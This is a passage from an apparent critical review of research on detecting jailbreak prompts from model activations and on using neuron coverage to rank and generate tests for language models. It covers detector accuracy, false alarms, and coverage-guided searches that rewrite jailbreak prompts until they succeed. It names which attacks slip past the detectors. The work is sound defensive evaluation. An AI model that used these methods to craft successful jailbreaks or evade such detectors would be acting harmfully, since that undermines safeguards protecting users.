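2. In each block, count the neurons that exceed the activation threshold. This gives 12 counts for OPT-125M, 32 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 for Pythia-12B.
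3. Feed the counts to a small neural network, which labels the prompt as ordinary or jailbreak.

The network has four hidden layers, with 256, 2,048, 512 and 128 neurons. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 2,500 ordinary questions from Alpaca-GPT4 and 2,500 jailbreak prompts from JailBreakV-28k. The version for Llama has about 1.6 million weights, which is a lot for 5,000 training examples of 32 numbers each.

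These counts don't depend on other prompts, whereas a gain in NC does. In the four-neuron example, the jailbreak prompt C adds nothing to NC once the harmless poem request D is in the suite, but C and D each have a count of two. So a prompt can have a high count without raising coverage, and the detector's accuracy is not evidence that coverage gains identify attacks.

The detector's training labels depend only on which dataset a prompt came from, so a jailbreak prompt that the model refuses still counts as an attack, even though Zhou and colleagues describe the output as showing whether a query triggers a jailbreak response. Detecting successful attacks would require labels based on the model's answers. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) used such labels to train classifiers on the hidden state of the last prompt token. On three models, the classifiers were over 80% accurate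 at predicting whether a jailbreak would succeed, compared with 50% for guessing, but the test prompts used the same types of attack as the training prompts.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on 500 further prompts from each training source and on four other sets. One of these, TruthfulQA, contains only ordinary questions. The other three contain jailbreak prompts from GCG, the template-based DeepInception and the automated tool Masterkey. The team had removed all GCG prompts from the JailBreakV training data.

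| Test prompts | Number | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 (ordinary) | 500 | 97.00% | 95.60% | 94.60% |
| TruthfulQA (ordinary) | 817 | 95.47% | 91.43% | 82.13% |
| JailBreakV (jailbreak) | 500 | 91.40% | 97.00% | 99.40% |
| GCG (jailbreak) | 200 | 88.50% | 86.00% | 77.00% |
| DeepInception (jailbreak) | 50 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Masterkey (jailbreak) | 200 | 99.00% | 93.50% | 97.00% |
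| Average of the six sets | | 95.23% | 93.92% | 91.69% |

The detector did well on some attacks that were not in its training data. But it did worst on GCG prompts on all three models, and it missed 23% of them on Pythia. The other attacks use templates or instructions, as many JailBreakV prompts do, so they may have been more similar to the training data than GCG was.

The 100% for DeepInception comes from only 50 prompts. A detector that missed 5% of such prompts would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time. The average gives this set the same weight as the 817 TruthfulQA questions.

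On every model, the detector raised more false alarms on ordinary questions from a new source than on those from a familiar one. On Pythia, it flagged 5.4% of Alpaca questions and 17.87% of TruthfulQA questions (146 of 817), although TruthfulQA contains no attacks.

The test sets include neither harmless requests in attack templates nor harmful requests without a template, so they don't show whether the detector responds to the template or to the harmful content.

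### Why the other methods did worse

Zhou and colleagues compared the detector with four other methods, two of which they ran in two versions. The detector had a much higher average on every model.

| Method | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation counts | 95.23% | 93.92% | 91.69% |
| Perplexity, whole prompt | 45.73% | 47.86% | 47.56% |
| Perplexity, 10-token window | 34.18% | 47.54% | 44.85% |
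| PARDEN, whole text | 45.38% | 67.23% | 38.38% |
| PARDEN, 30-token window | 42.89% | 67.60% | 37.78% |
| Self-reminder (attacks only) | 11.25% | 73.63% | 10.63% |
| Clustering | 57.73% | 76.80% | 44.99% |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A perplexity filter flags prompts whose perplexity is above a cut-off, which Zhou and colleagues set at the highest value among the malicious requests in AdvBench. The filter rarely flagged ordinary questions. The whole-prompt version caught between 67% and 81.5% of GCG prompts, whose odd suffixes raise perplexity, but it caught none of the DeepInception or Masterkey prompts, because their templates are written in fluent sentences.

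PARDEN prompts the model to repeat its own answer. A safety-trained model should refuse to repeat harmful text, so a poor copy suggests that the answer was harmful. OPT and Pythia often fail to refuse, which probably explains why PARDEN missed most attacks on them. On Llama it caught most attacks, but the whole-text version also flagged 43% of Alpaca questions and 61% of TruthfulQA questions. Llama may have copied its harmless answers too loosely to pass the fixed cut-off of 0.6.

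Self-reminder is a defense that adds text to the prompt reminding the model to answer responsibly. It doesn't label prompts, so it has no score for ordinary questions. It depends on the model's tendency to refuse, which is why it stopped 73.63% of attacks on Llama but only about 11% on OPT and Pythia.

The clustering method finds one center for the ordinary training prompts and one for the jailbreak training prompts, then gives each new prompt the label of the nearer center. A prompt from a new source may be far from both centers, in which case a small difference in distance determines its label. The method labeled every TruthfulQA question as a jailbreak on Llama and every GCG prompt as ordinary on Pythia.

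The comparison favors the detector because, among the methods it was compared with, only the clustering method used the same 5,000 training prompts. Perplexity and PARDEN each used a single cut-off and were not trained on jailbreak prompts. A fairer comparison would be with another trained classifier that uses either the hidden states or just the words of the prompt.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

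The tests also make attacks far more common than they would be on most services. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. On Llama, the detector caught 97% of JailBreakV prompts and flagged 4.4% of Alpaca questions. If it did equally well on real traffic, 100,000 prompts would give these results:

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 97 |
| Ordinary prompts | 99,900 | 4,396 |
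| Total | 100,000 | 4,493 |

Only 97 of the 4,493 flagged prompts, or about 2%, are attacks. In general, the share is

share of flagged prompts that are attacks = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all prompts that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the share of ordinary prompts that it flags. If f rises to the 8.57% that Llama's detector showed on TruthfulQA, the result falls to about 1%. If one prompt in ten is an attack, as might happen on an account already under suspicion, the result is 71% with the original rates.

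If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of ordinary prompts for half of its flags to be correct. The test with 500 Alpaca questions is too small to confirm a rate that low, since we would expect one false alarm or none.

The detector could still be useful as a first filter. A slower and more accurate check would then have to examine about 4,500 prompts instead of 100,000, and the filter would miss only three of the 100 attacks. But the second check would have to separate the other 97 attacks from about 4,400 harmless prompts.

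### What do the counts add to hidden states?

A linear classifier on hidden states, often called a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a cut-off, the probe flags the prompt. For one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the probe needs 4,096 weights, compared with 1.6 million in Zhou and colleagues' network.

The counts don't show which neurons are active. If we raise the threshold in the four-neuron example to 0.65, the ordinary question A activates only neuron 1 and the jailbreak prompt C activates only neuron 3. Both have a count of one, so no classifier could tell them apart from the counts. A linear probe could subtract neuron 1's activation from neuron 3's, which gives −0.8 for A, −0.7 for its paraphrase B and 0.6 for C. But the harmless poem request D would get 0.5, so the extra information does not prevent false alarms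 on unusual prompts.

Discarding information might even help a classifier do better on new prompts, because with only 32 numbers per prompt it has less opportunity to learn the subjects and phrases of its training data. The clustering experiment offers weak support for this, since it used hidden states and did badly on new sources. The support is weak because the experiment used a nearest-center rule, which can't learn to ignore unhelpful parts of the hidden state as a trained linear probe can.

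*Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared in the same month as Zhou and colleagues' paper, trained simple classifiers on hidden states from ordinary prompts and from harmful prompts that Llama 2 or Vicuna had refused. The training data contained no jailbreak prompts, but the classifiers for the first twelve layers identified them with over 80% accuracy. These results can't be compared directly with the activation counts because the test data differ.

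To find out what the counts add, researchers could train a linear probe on the same 5,000 prompts and test it on the same six sets. They could also train one classifier on the prompts' words and another on their length alone. If length predicted jailbreaks nearly as well as the counts, there would be little reason to record activations.

### Do these detectors recognize harm or wording?

Later work gives good reason to include a classifier that uses only words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear-type classifiers on the last token's hidden state in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. These classifiers were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A naive Bayes classifier that used only the frequency of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% on the same kind of test.

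Accuracy fell sharply on new datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, one classifier correctly classified 99.5% of test prompts from the training datasets but detected only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. Using the first or a middle layer instead of the last did not solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On AdvBench with Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier labeled only 20.6% of these harmless versions correctly. After GPT-4o reworded them, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The classifier had apparently learned the phrasing of the harmful dataset. Certain words also misled it, with false alarm rates between 40% and 80% on harmless questions from the XSTest test set, such as "How to kill a Python process".

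When the researchers asked the same models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate. So the models could recognize harmful requests, but the classifiers didn't make good use of that ability.

These experiments mostly concern direct harmful requests, which may be harder to separate from ordinary questions than jailbreak prompts with long templates. Each classifier was also trained on only one harmful and one ordinary dataset. Zhou and colleagues' training set has the same weakness, because every Alpaca prompt is ordinary and every JailBreakV prompt is an attack. A classifier can do well on such data by telling the two datasets apart, even if it can't recognize attacks in general.

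More varied training data helps, but probes still perform worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, then trained linear probes with one dataset left out at a time and tested them on that dataset. He measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

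The results for individual datasets varied much more. The Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench requests without having been trained on them, far more than Wang and colleagues' classifiers did, but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests. It also flagged 17.4% of ordinary emails from the company Enron, but only 0.4% of Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. The false alarm rate on a single ordinary dataset, such as Alpaca, is therefore a poor guide to what users would experience.

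Fomin also trained a classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time. A detector could therefore easily learn to recognize datasets, though this doesn't prove that doing so caused the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources failed to close the gap.

On new datasets, a larger classifier with one hidden layer had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. The same may not happen with activation counts, but the result raises the possibility that Zhou and colleagues' four hidden layers made their detector worse on unfamiliar prompts.

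*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak and ordinary prompts become separable in a model's early layers. Its test set was nominally separate, but the 200 prompts in it came from the same collection as the jailbreak prompts in its training dataset. This makes the test a weak check on new kinds of attack, even if no prompt appeared in both sets.

### Selecting the neurons that matter

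*From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and did not count all neurons equally. In its first experiment, linear classifiers that each used a single layer were nearly 100% accurate on familiar data, but none exceeded 80% on its worst test set.

They then looked for neurons that affect whether a jailbreak succeeds, which they call JailNeurons. In each layer, they found a small set of neurons that, when suppressed, shifted the start of the model's answer from "Sure" toward "Sorry". These made up less than 2% of all neurons at the settings they preferred. Suppressing them in one layer raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to between 0.20 and 0.46, while suppressing five times as many random neurons left it at 0.005 or less. The detector is a linear classifier that uses these neurons' activations from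 layers spread throughout the model.

With the model LLaVA, the detector caught 94.2% of attacks of a type missing from its training data and flagged 1.9% of ordinary text prompts from a set it also had not trained on. A classifier that used all the neurons in the same layers caught 87.4% of the attacks and flagged 44.2% of the ordinary prompts. Selecting neurons therefore greatly reduced false alarms, which matter most when attacks are rare.

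The result depended heavily on the training data. When Gan and colleagues trained the detector on a narrower set of attacks, it caught only 52.4% of attacks of the same unfamiliar type. When they trained it with a different set of ordinary examples, its false alarm rate on text prompts was 34.6%. Even the best version flagged 17% of XSTest and 39% of OR-Bench, two collections of mostly harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They also compared settings using accuracy on the test datasets, so their figures for unfamiliar prompts may be somewhat optimistic.

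David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve the activations used by a probe by appending an instruction that asked the model to classify the user's message. They recorded the hidden state at the end of that instruction. On datasets the probe had not seen, this raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain seems to come mainly from asking for a classification. However, naming the real categories helped when the probe was allowed very few false positives.

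They also cite an earlier probe that caught 43% of its targets when allowed to flag only 1% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 4% of the prompts flagged by a probe with these rates would be attacks. This is twice the share in the Llama example, but the probe would miss more than half of the attacks.

None of these accuracy figures should be read as a guarantee against attackers who know about a detector and adapt to it.

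The strongest argument for detectors that use activations is that they need little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds far less computation than a second language model would. But probes trained on short prompts did not work reliably on long ones, and training on long prompts took more than ten times as much computation for similar results. Zhou and colleagues trained their detector on short everyday questions as examples of ordinary use, so their results don't show how often it would flag a long ordinary prompt, such as a request to summarize a pasted contract.

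## Can coverage choose which tests to run first?

Coverage can help a tester filter out redundant prompts, but little good evidence shows that it can find the prompts most likely to make a model fail. Test prioritization includes both tasks, which can conflict. For example, a close rewording of a jailbreak prompt that has just succeeded is redundant, but it is also very likely to make the model fail again.

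Testers have to choose which tests to run first because checking answers takes a lot of work. *Fault Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that revealing faults requires the correct answers, and that labeling data takes a lot of time and human effort. For jailbreak prompts, a person or another model has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

A tester can rank prompts by giving each one a fixed coverage score, or by repeatedly picking the prompt that adds the most coverage to those already picked. In the four-neuron example, the jailbreak prompt C and the harmless poem request D both activate neurons 3 and 4, while the ordinary question A activates only neuron 1. Fixed scores put C and D ahead of A. The second method picks C first and A second, because D adds nothing after C. Most of the experiments below use fixed scores, so they can put two nearly identical prompts at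 the top of the list.

### Sorting paraphrases from jailbreak prompts

Zhou and colleagues measured the average rise in coverage from adding a single paraphrase to their base suite of 1,500 ordinary questions, and used it as a threshold. They prioritized prompts that raised coverage by more than this threshold and treated those that raised it by less as redundant. They tested this rule on 500 paraphrases and 500 jailbreak prompts from JailBreakV.

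They presumably used NC in the attention layers, which they had found effective. If so, the threshold is very small. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, dividing the total gains by 500 gives just over four new attention neurons per paraphrase and about 25 per jailbreak prompt, out of roughly 131,000. (The true averages are somewhat higher, since several prompts can activate the same new neuron.)

| Model | Paraphrases classed as redundant | Jailbreak prompts given priority | Average |
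|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 91.6% | 77.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 83.4% | 97.8% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 72.6% | 94.6% | 83.6% |

The rule keeps 489 of the 500 jailbreak prompts on Llama and 388 on OPT. It keeps 83 paraphrases on Llama and 137 on Pythia.

A different set of paraphrases could produce quite a different threshold. On OPT, nearly 92% of the paraphrases had below-average gains, so a few with unusually large gains must have pulled the average up. Zhou and colleagues also appear to have tested the rule on the same paraphrases they used to set it.

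More seriously, the experiment only sorts prompts into two groups that the tester can already tell apart. Zhou and colleagues do not report checking whether any of the 500 jailbreak prompts succeeded against these models, so the accuracies don't show how many failures the rule would find.

Suppose that 50 of the jailbreak prompts succeed on Llama, and that the rule is no more likely to keep these than the others. The tester would then run 572 prompts and find about 49 failures. Running only the 500 jailbreak prompts, without using coverage, would find all 50. A tester with time for only 100 prompts would need to know which jailbreak prompts to run first, but the experiment did not test the order within that group.

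Coverage might still rank successful jailbreak prompts above unsuccessful ones, but the closest evidence is discouraging. Ren and colleagues found that errors added very little coverage of their own.

The result is more useful as evidence about redundancy, because the rule recognized most paraphrases. However, a good filter must also keep ordinary questions on new subjects, and the test included no such questions. The results from the replacement suites suggest that new questions add more NC than paraphrases do, at least as a group. They don't show how many new questions would pass the threshold individually.

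The rule also can't remove jailbreak prompts that repeat one another, because it compares each one with the same base suite of ordinary questions. Two hundred prompts built from one template could all pass. A tester with thousands of jailbreak prompts would probably care more about those repeats than about paraphrases of everyday questions.

### Ranking prompts with LeCov

Xie and colleagues ranked prompts by coverage, using one of their nine LeCov criteria, and selected the top 5%, 10% or 15%. They reported results for LLaMA2-7B and Vicuna on four datasets. TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions, and a failure is an untruthful answer. RealToxicityPrompts contains the beginnings of texts, and a failure is a toxic continuation. None of the datasets consists of jailbreak prompts.

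They compared LeCov with random choice and with three methods that rank prompts by the model's uncertainty. If the model gives three possible outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the methods work like this:

- DeepGini subtracts the sum of the squared probabilities from 1, which gives 0.62.
- MaxP uses the highest probability, 0.5.
- Margin uses the gap between the two highest, 0.2.

A more confident model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would have a DeepGini of 0.185, a MaxP of 0.9 and a Margin of 0.85. A high DeepGini, a low MaxP or a low Margin is a sign of uncertainty, so prompts with those scores are run first.

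The results are hard to interpret because of how Xie and colleagues measured success. They report the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE), where lower is better:

MAE = (1 / n) × Σ |yᵢ − sᵢ|

MSE = (1 / n) × Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)²

Normally, y is a true value and s is a prediction of it. The paper does not explain what the two values are here.

If s were the coverage score and y were 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound answer, these measures would be a poor way to evaluate a ranking. Suppose two prompts fail and a third does not. Scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 put the failures first but have an MAE of 0.57. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 put the sound answer first but have a better MAE of 0.43.

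On RealToxicityPrompts, the MAE and MSE are the same (both 0.95 in one case), which happens when every individual error is 0 or 1, because squaring changes neither. The error could therefore simply be the share of selected prompts that did not fail, which would be a more sensible way to judge a ranking. On the factual questions, the MSE is lower than the MAE, as it would be if the judge gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't confirm this reading.

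The table shows the approximate MAE on Vicuna, averaged over the budgets, for random choice and three of the nine criteria. FHNC counts neurons that are active at many steps of an answer, KSAC uses the skewness of the attention outputs, and KMLC uses the likelihood of the answer.

| Dataset | Random | FHNC | KSAC | KMLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| NQ-Open | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
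| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On NQ-Open, FHNC is clearly better than random choice, while KSAC makes almost no difference. On RealToxicityPrompts, all three criteria are worse than random choice. If the error is the share of prompts that did not fail, about 16 of every 100 randomly chosen prompts produced toxic text, compared with about five of those FHNC selected. The three uncertainty methods did about as badly as FHNC. KKAC, which uses the kurtosis of the attention outputs, did slightly better than random choice, with an error of about 0.80.

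Xie and colleagues conclude that their criteria typically outperform existing methods. The best criterion in each case does, but which one is best depends on the dataset and the model. KMLC helped on TriviaQA but hurt on NQ-Open, although both consist of factual questions. On LLaMA2-7B, KMLC did worse than random choice even on TriviaQA (about 0.71 compared with 0.61).

A tester has to pick a criterion before knowing which prompts fail. With nine criteria, one will often look good by chance. The paper suggests starting with KSAC or FHNC. KSAC did well on LLaMA2-7B with NQ-Open (about 0.52 compared with 0.63), but it did not beat random choice on any of the three datasets in the table.

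Some of the differences may also be noise, and the paper gives no error bars. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a 5% budget selects only about 41. If about half of those fail, chance would typically shift the share of failures by around 8 percentage points, which is as large as FHNC's advantage on NQ-Open.

LeCov's ranking also saves less work than it may seem to. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clotho* that existing measures of uncertainty and test adequacy typically require the model to produce its full output. LeCov does too, because it takes measurements at every token of the answer. Before LeCov can rank 10,000 prompts, the model must answer all of them, so the tester saves only the effort of judging the answers. That could be worthwhile if people are the judges, but it matters less with automated judges, which Xie and colleagues used.

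Longer answers give neurons more chances to cross a threshold, so sorting by coverage may partly sort by length. Ranking the answers by length alone would be an easy comparison to add.

### Filtering a mixed pool

Wei and colleagues tested RACC, their method that measures activity along directions found with harmful prompts, on both tasks. For the filtering task, they built pools in which half of the candidates were new harmful prompts, which they call valid. The invalid half mixed paraphrases with ordinary instructions. They divided each pool into equal-sized batches and ranked them by how much each raised the coverage of a fixed base set.

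The table compares the average of RACC's six criteria, and the averages of its two groups of three, with the average of the five older neuron-level criteria. Each figure is the share of valid prompts among those selected after half of the batches had been taken, averaged over Vicuna, Llama and Qwen.

| Ranking | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| RACC, single directions | 0.747 | 0.655 |
| RACC, combinations | 0.660 | 0.671 |
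| RACC, all six criteria | 0.700 | 0.671 |
| Five older criteria | 0.253 | 0.376 |

The paper includes no random ranking, but half of each pool is valid, so a random order should score about 0.5. RACC scores well above that and the older criteria score well below it, so ranking this pool by neuron-level coverage would be worse than picking batches at random.

The older criteria do contain useful information here, but they tend to rank valid tests last. On SorryBench, 25.3% of the tests in the half they ranked first were valid, so 74.7% of those in the other half must have been valid. Reversing their ranking would therefore match RACC's best result. On ORBench, the reversed ranking would score 0.624, a little below RACC.

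This fits the finding that ordinary prompts raise neuron-level coverage when the base suite consists of harmful ones. The most unfamiliar prompts in the pool are the ones the tester wants to remove. But reversing the order would not be a good general solution, because it would also delay harmful prompts on new subjects.

This comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. It uses only the average of the older criteria, and NC was saturated at the chosen threshold, so the comparison does not show how a well-tuned NC would rank the batches by itself. The individual models' SorryBench scores are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each selection contained only about 50 prompts.

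There are also simpler ways to clean up such a pool. The models that Wang and colleagues tested were very accurate when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, so a tester could ask that question to remove ordinary instructions, then compare the remaining texts to find paraphrases. RACC would be worth using as a filter only if it worked better than this combination or took less computation.

Valid prompts in this experiment are harmful prompts that are not paraphrases. The model may refuse all of these prompts, so good filtering is not evidence that RACC finds failures.

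### Selecting attacks that succeed

RACC's other experiment comes closest to finding failures within a budget. Wei and colleagues built pools of jailbreak attempts from SorryBench, of which 70% had failed and 30% had succeeded. They grouped the attempts into batches, each from a single harm category, and ranked the batches by coverage gain. The table shows the number of successful attacks in the first half of the batches, averaged over five random seeds.

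| Ranking | Vicuna | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACC, single directions | 140 | 93 | 108 | 113.7 |
| RACC, combinations | 144 | 74 | 128 | 115.3 |
| RACC, all six criteria | 147 | 81 | 103 | 110.3 |
| Five older criteria | 112 | 72 | 82 | 88.7 |

On average, RACC selected between 24% and 30% more successful attacks than the older criteria. The advantage was smallest on Llama, where the combination criteria found 74 and the older criteria found 72. Unlike LeCov, RACC needs only the activations from reading the prompt, so the tester can rank the attempts before the model writes any answers.

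This experiment again has no random ranking for comparison. However, the researchers plotted the cumulative number of successful attacks against the share of batches selected and calculated the area under the curve, which should be about 0.5 for a random order. A perfect order should give about 0.85 if the successful attacks could all come first. RACC scored between 0.663 and 0.698, and the older criteria scored 0.561.

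Neuron-level coverage was slightly better than chance at choosing which tests to run first, although it was much worse than chance at filtering. The difference probably arose because this pool contained only jailbreak attempts. Without ordinary instructions to raise coverage, the older criteria no longer put the least useful prompts first.

The grouping by category makes it harder to say what RACC detected. If every batch had contained 30% successful attacks, no ranking of batches could have done better than chance, so the successes must have been concentrated in some batches, and probably in some categories. RACC may have ranked highly the subjects on which attacks tend to succeed, without identifying which attempts on a given subject would succeed.

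This would help explain why RACC ranked batches with many successes ahead of the others on Vicuna, even though successful jailbreak prompts raised RACC no more than plain harmful prompts on the same model and benchmark. To separate the two effects, the researchers could rank individual attempts within one category. They could also compare RACC with a tester who tries a few prompts from each category and then concentrates on the categories with the most successes.

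Wei and colleagues also counted how many harm categories each selection covered, since a tester usually wants varied failures. Halfway through the batches, RACC's single-direction criteria had covered an average of 38.1 of SorryBench's 44 categories, compared with 33.1 for the older criteria.

A random selection might also produce counts this high. If each category had two batches, a random half of the batches would include about 33 categories. With three batches per category, it would include between 38 and 39. RACC's selection was more varied than that of the older criteria, but without a random ranking we can't tell whether it was more varied than a random selection.

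## Can coverage guide the generation of new tests?

In three experiments with language models, coverage-guided searches found more failures than random ones, but it is much less clear that coverage was the reason. In the only experiment with jailbreak prompts, the coverage-guided search was already three times as successful as the random search before coverage had influenced any choice.

### Why keep prompts that raise coverage?

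Coverage-guided generation takes a prompt from a queue and changes it. If the new version raises coverage without making the model fail, it joins the queue for further changes. Programmers call this coverage-guided fuzzing and call the starting prompts seeds.

Fuzzing works well on ordinary programs because new coverage is often a sign of progress. Suppose a program crashes on one particular four-letter word and checks the word one letter at a time. Guessing whole words at random would take about 457,000 attempts on average (26⁴). But a guess with the right first letter makes the program run a line that no earlier guess reached, so the fuzzer keeps that guess and moves on to the second letter. Each letter takes about 26 attempts, so the fuzzer finds the whole word in roughly 100.

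A language model may have no such sequence of steps. A refused prompt that activates new neurons might be closer to getting a harmful answer, or it might just be about a different topic. The search works only if prompts that raise coverage are better starting points for further changes than prompts that don't.

The difference in coverage between known jailbreak prompts and paraphrases doesn't show whether coverage can guide the generation of new tests. Those experiments measured the coverage of finished attacks, while a search has to get from prompts that fail to prompts that succeed. The search will also encounter many harmless prompts that raise coverage.

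The four-neuron example shows how a search could go wrong. Suppose the suite contains the ordinary question A and its paraphrase B, and the program's next variant is D, the harmless poem request in an odd format. D activates neurons 3 and 4, which raises NC from 1/4 to 3/4, so the program keeps it. The program then tries the jailbreak prompt C, which the model refuses. C activates the same two neurons as D, so it adds no coverage. The program discards C, although one more change might have made the jailbreak succeed, and continues with variations on the poem request.

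### Five jailbreak prompts and their rewrites

Zhou and colleagues tested coverage-guided generation on Llama-2-7B-Chat in what they call a preliminary exploration. They began with five jailbreak prompts. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote ten new versions of each current prompt, and the version that raised coverage most replaced it in the next round. The comparison search picked each replacement at random. Each search produced 250 prompts.

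The paper counts the successful prompts for each round but doesn't say whether the counts are running totals. If they are, the last two columns of the table show the new successes in each round.

| Round | Coverage, published count | Random, published count | Coverage, new successes | Random, new successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
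| 4 | 24 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 3 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether its success counts are separate for each round or running totals. It describes the coverage-guided search as "producing" 11, 19, 24 and 32 successes in rounds 2 to 5, which suggests separate counts. But neither series ever falls, as we would expect of running totals, and separate counts would mean that the random search improved from 2 successes in 50 prompts to 12 in 50, although nothing in it favored successful prompts. If the counts are running totals, coverage guidance succeeded with 32 of 250 prompts (12.8%) and random choice with 12 (4.8%). If they are separate, the totals are 92 (36.8%) and 31 (12.4%).

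The first round is a problem on either reading, because coverage only decides which rewrite to continue with and so can't affect the results until round 2. In round 1, both searches just used GPT-4 to rewrite the seeds, apparently the same five, yet one had six successes and the other had two. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 27% of the time even if all 100 prompts were independent, so luck is a reasonable explanation.

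The later rounds did little to widen the relative gap between the two searches. If the counts are running totals, the success rate went from 12% of prompts in the first round to 13% after that for the coverage-guided search, and from 4% to 5% for the random search. If they are separate counts, successes per round grew about fivefold with coverage and sixfold without it. Neither reading suggests that coverage was guiding the search toward weaknesses, although a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed with numbers this small.

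### How certain is the difference?

A standard significance test comparing 32 successes with 12 gives a p-value of about 0.002, which would normally count as strong evidence. But the test assumes that the 500 prompts are independent trials, and they all descend from five seeds. Rewrites of the same prompt will tend to succeed or fail together. Each seed has 50 descendants in each search, so all 32 successes could have come from one seed.

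Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of prompts from each seed and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 50 and r = 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 250 prompts carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. The p-value rises to about 0.19. We don't know the real value of r, because the paper doesn't break down the successes by seed, but even a weak correlation makes a large difference.

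Repeating the whole experiment with other seeds would be the best remedy. Zhou and colleagues say they repeated key experiments more than three times and averaged the results, but they don't say which experiments. All ten counts here are whole numbers, which averages rarely are, so they probably come from a single run unless the researchers rounded them.

### Other ways to choose the next prompt

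Random choice is also a weak baseline. A tester could instead pick the rewrite whose wording differs most from the earlier prompts, which needs no access to the model's activations. Since unfamiliar text tends to raise coverage, this rule might often choose the same rewrite as a coverage-based rule. If it found as many successes, testers would have no reason to record activations.

Another option is to have a second model score each answer by how close it comes to giving the harmful content, and continue with the prompt that scores highest. This score measures progress toward a failure directly. It would also add little work, since all 250 answers had to be judged anyway to count the successes. Without comparisons like these, the experiment could show at most that coverage is better than no guidance.

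### Searching for false and toxic answers

Xie and colleagues used their LeCov criteria to guide a search for other kinds of failure, namely untruthful and toxic answers. They used the same four datasets as in their ranking experiment and identified the failures with two automated judges, GPT-judge and LLaMaGuard. Since these datasets don't consist of jailbreak prompts, the results are more relevant to coverage guidance in general than to its use against attacks.

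The program changed prompts in five ways:

- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- inserting words
- swapping two words
- inserting punctuation marks

One baseline was the same search with a random choice in place of the coverage check. The other two were versions of AutoDAN, a method designed to write jailbreak prompts, so they may have been at a disadvantage when the goal was to elicit a wrong answer to a trivia question.

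On LLaMA2-7B, the average success rate was 76% for LeCov's criteria and 57% for the baselines. On Vicuna, it was 49% and 43%. These figures compare the average of the LeCov criteria with the average of three baselines, so they don't show how much better coverage was than random choice alone. The paper gives more detail for LLaMA2-7B on NQ-Open:

| Search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 60% |
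| AutoDAN, simple version | 66% |
| AutoDAN, hierarchical version | 70% |
| LeCov with IHNC | 86% |

IHNC, the criterion in the last row, is the share of neurons that exceed a threshold at one or more steps of an answer. Its 26-point lead over random choice is large, but it is one of the best results in the paper. The paper doesn't state how many prompts each search tested or how many times the researchers ran it. With 100 prompts per search, chance would typically shift the difference between two searches by about 7 points, more than the average lead on Vicuna. With 1,000 prompts, the shift would be about 2 points.

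The success rates also include failures that the search did not cause. Models answer many unmodified trivia questions incorrectly, and random search reached a 60% success rate on NQ-Open. Counting the seeds that failed before any changes would show how much the search added.

Some of the changes may also have altered the question. Deleting "South" from "What is the largest city in South Australia?", for example, changes the correct answer from Adelaide to Sydney. A judge that still used Adelaide as the correct answer would mark the model wrong for answering Sydney. Ren and colleagues left word swaps out of their own experiment for this reason, pointing out that "I saw a man with a telescope" means something different from "I saw a telescope with a man".

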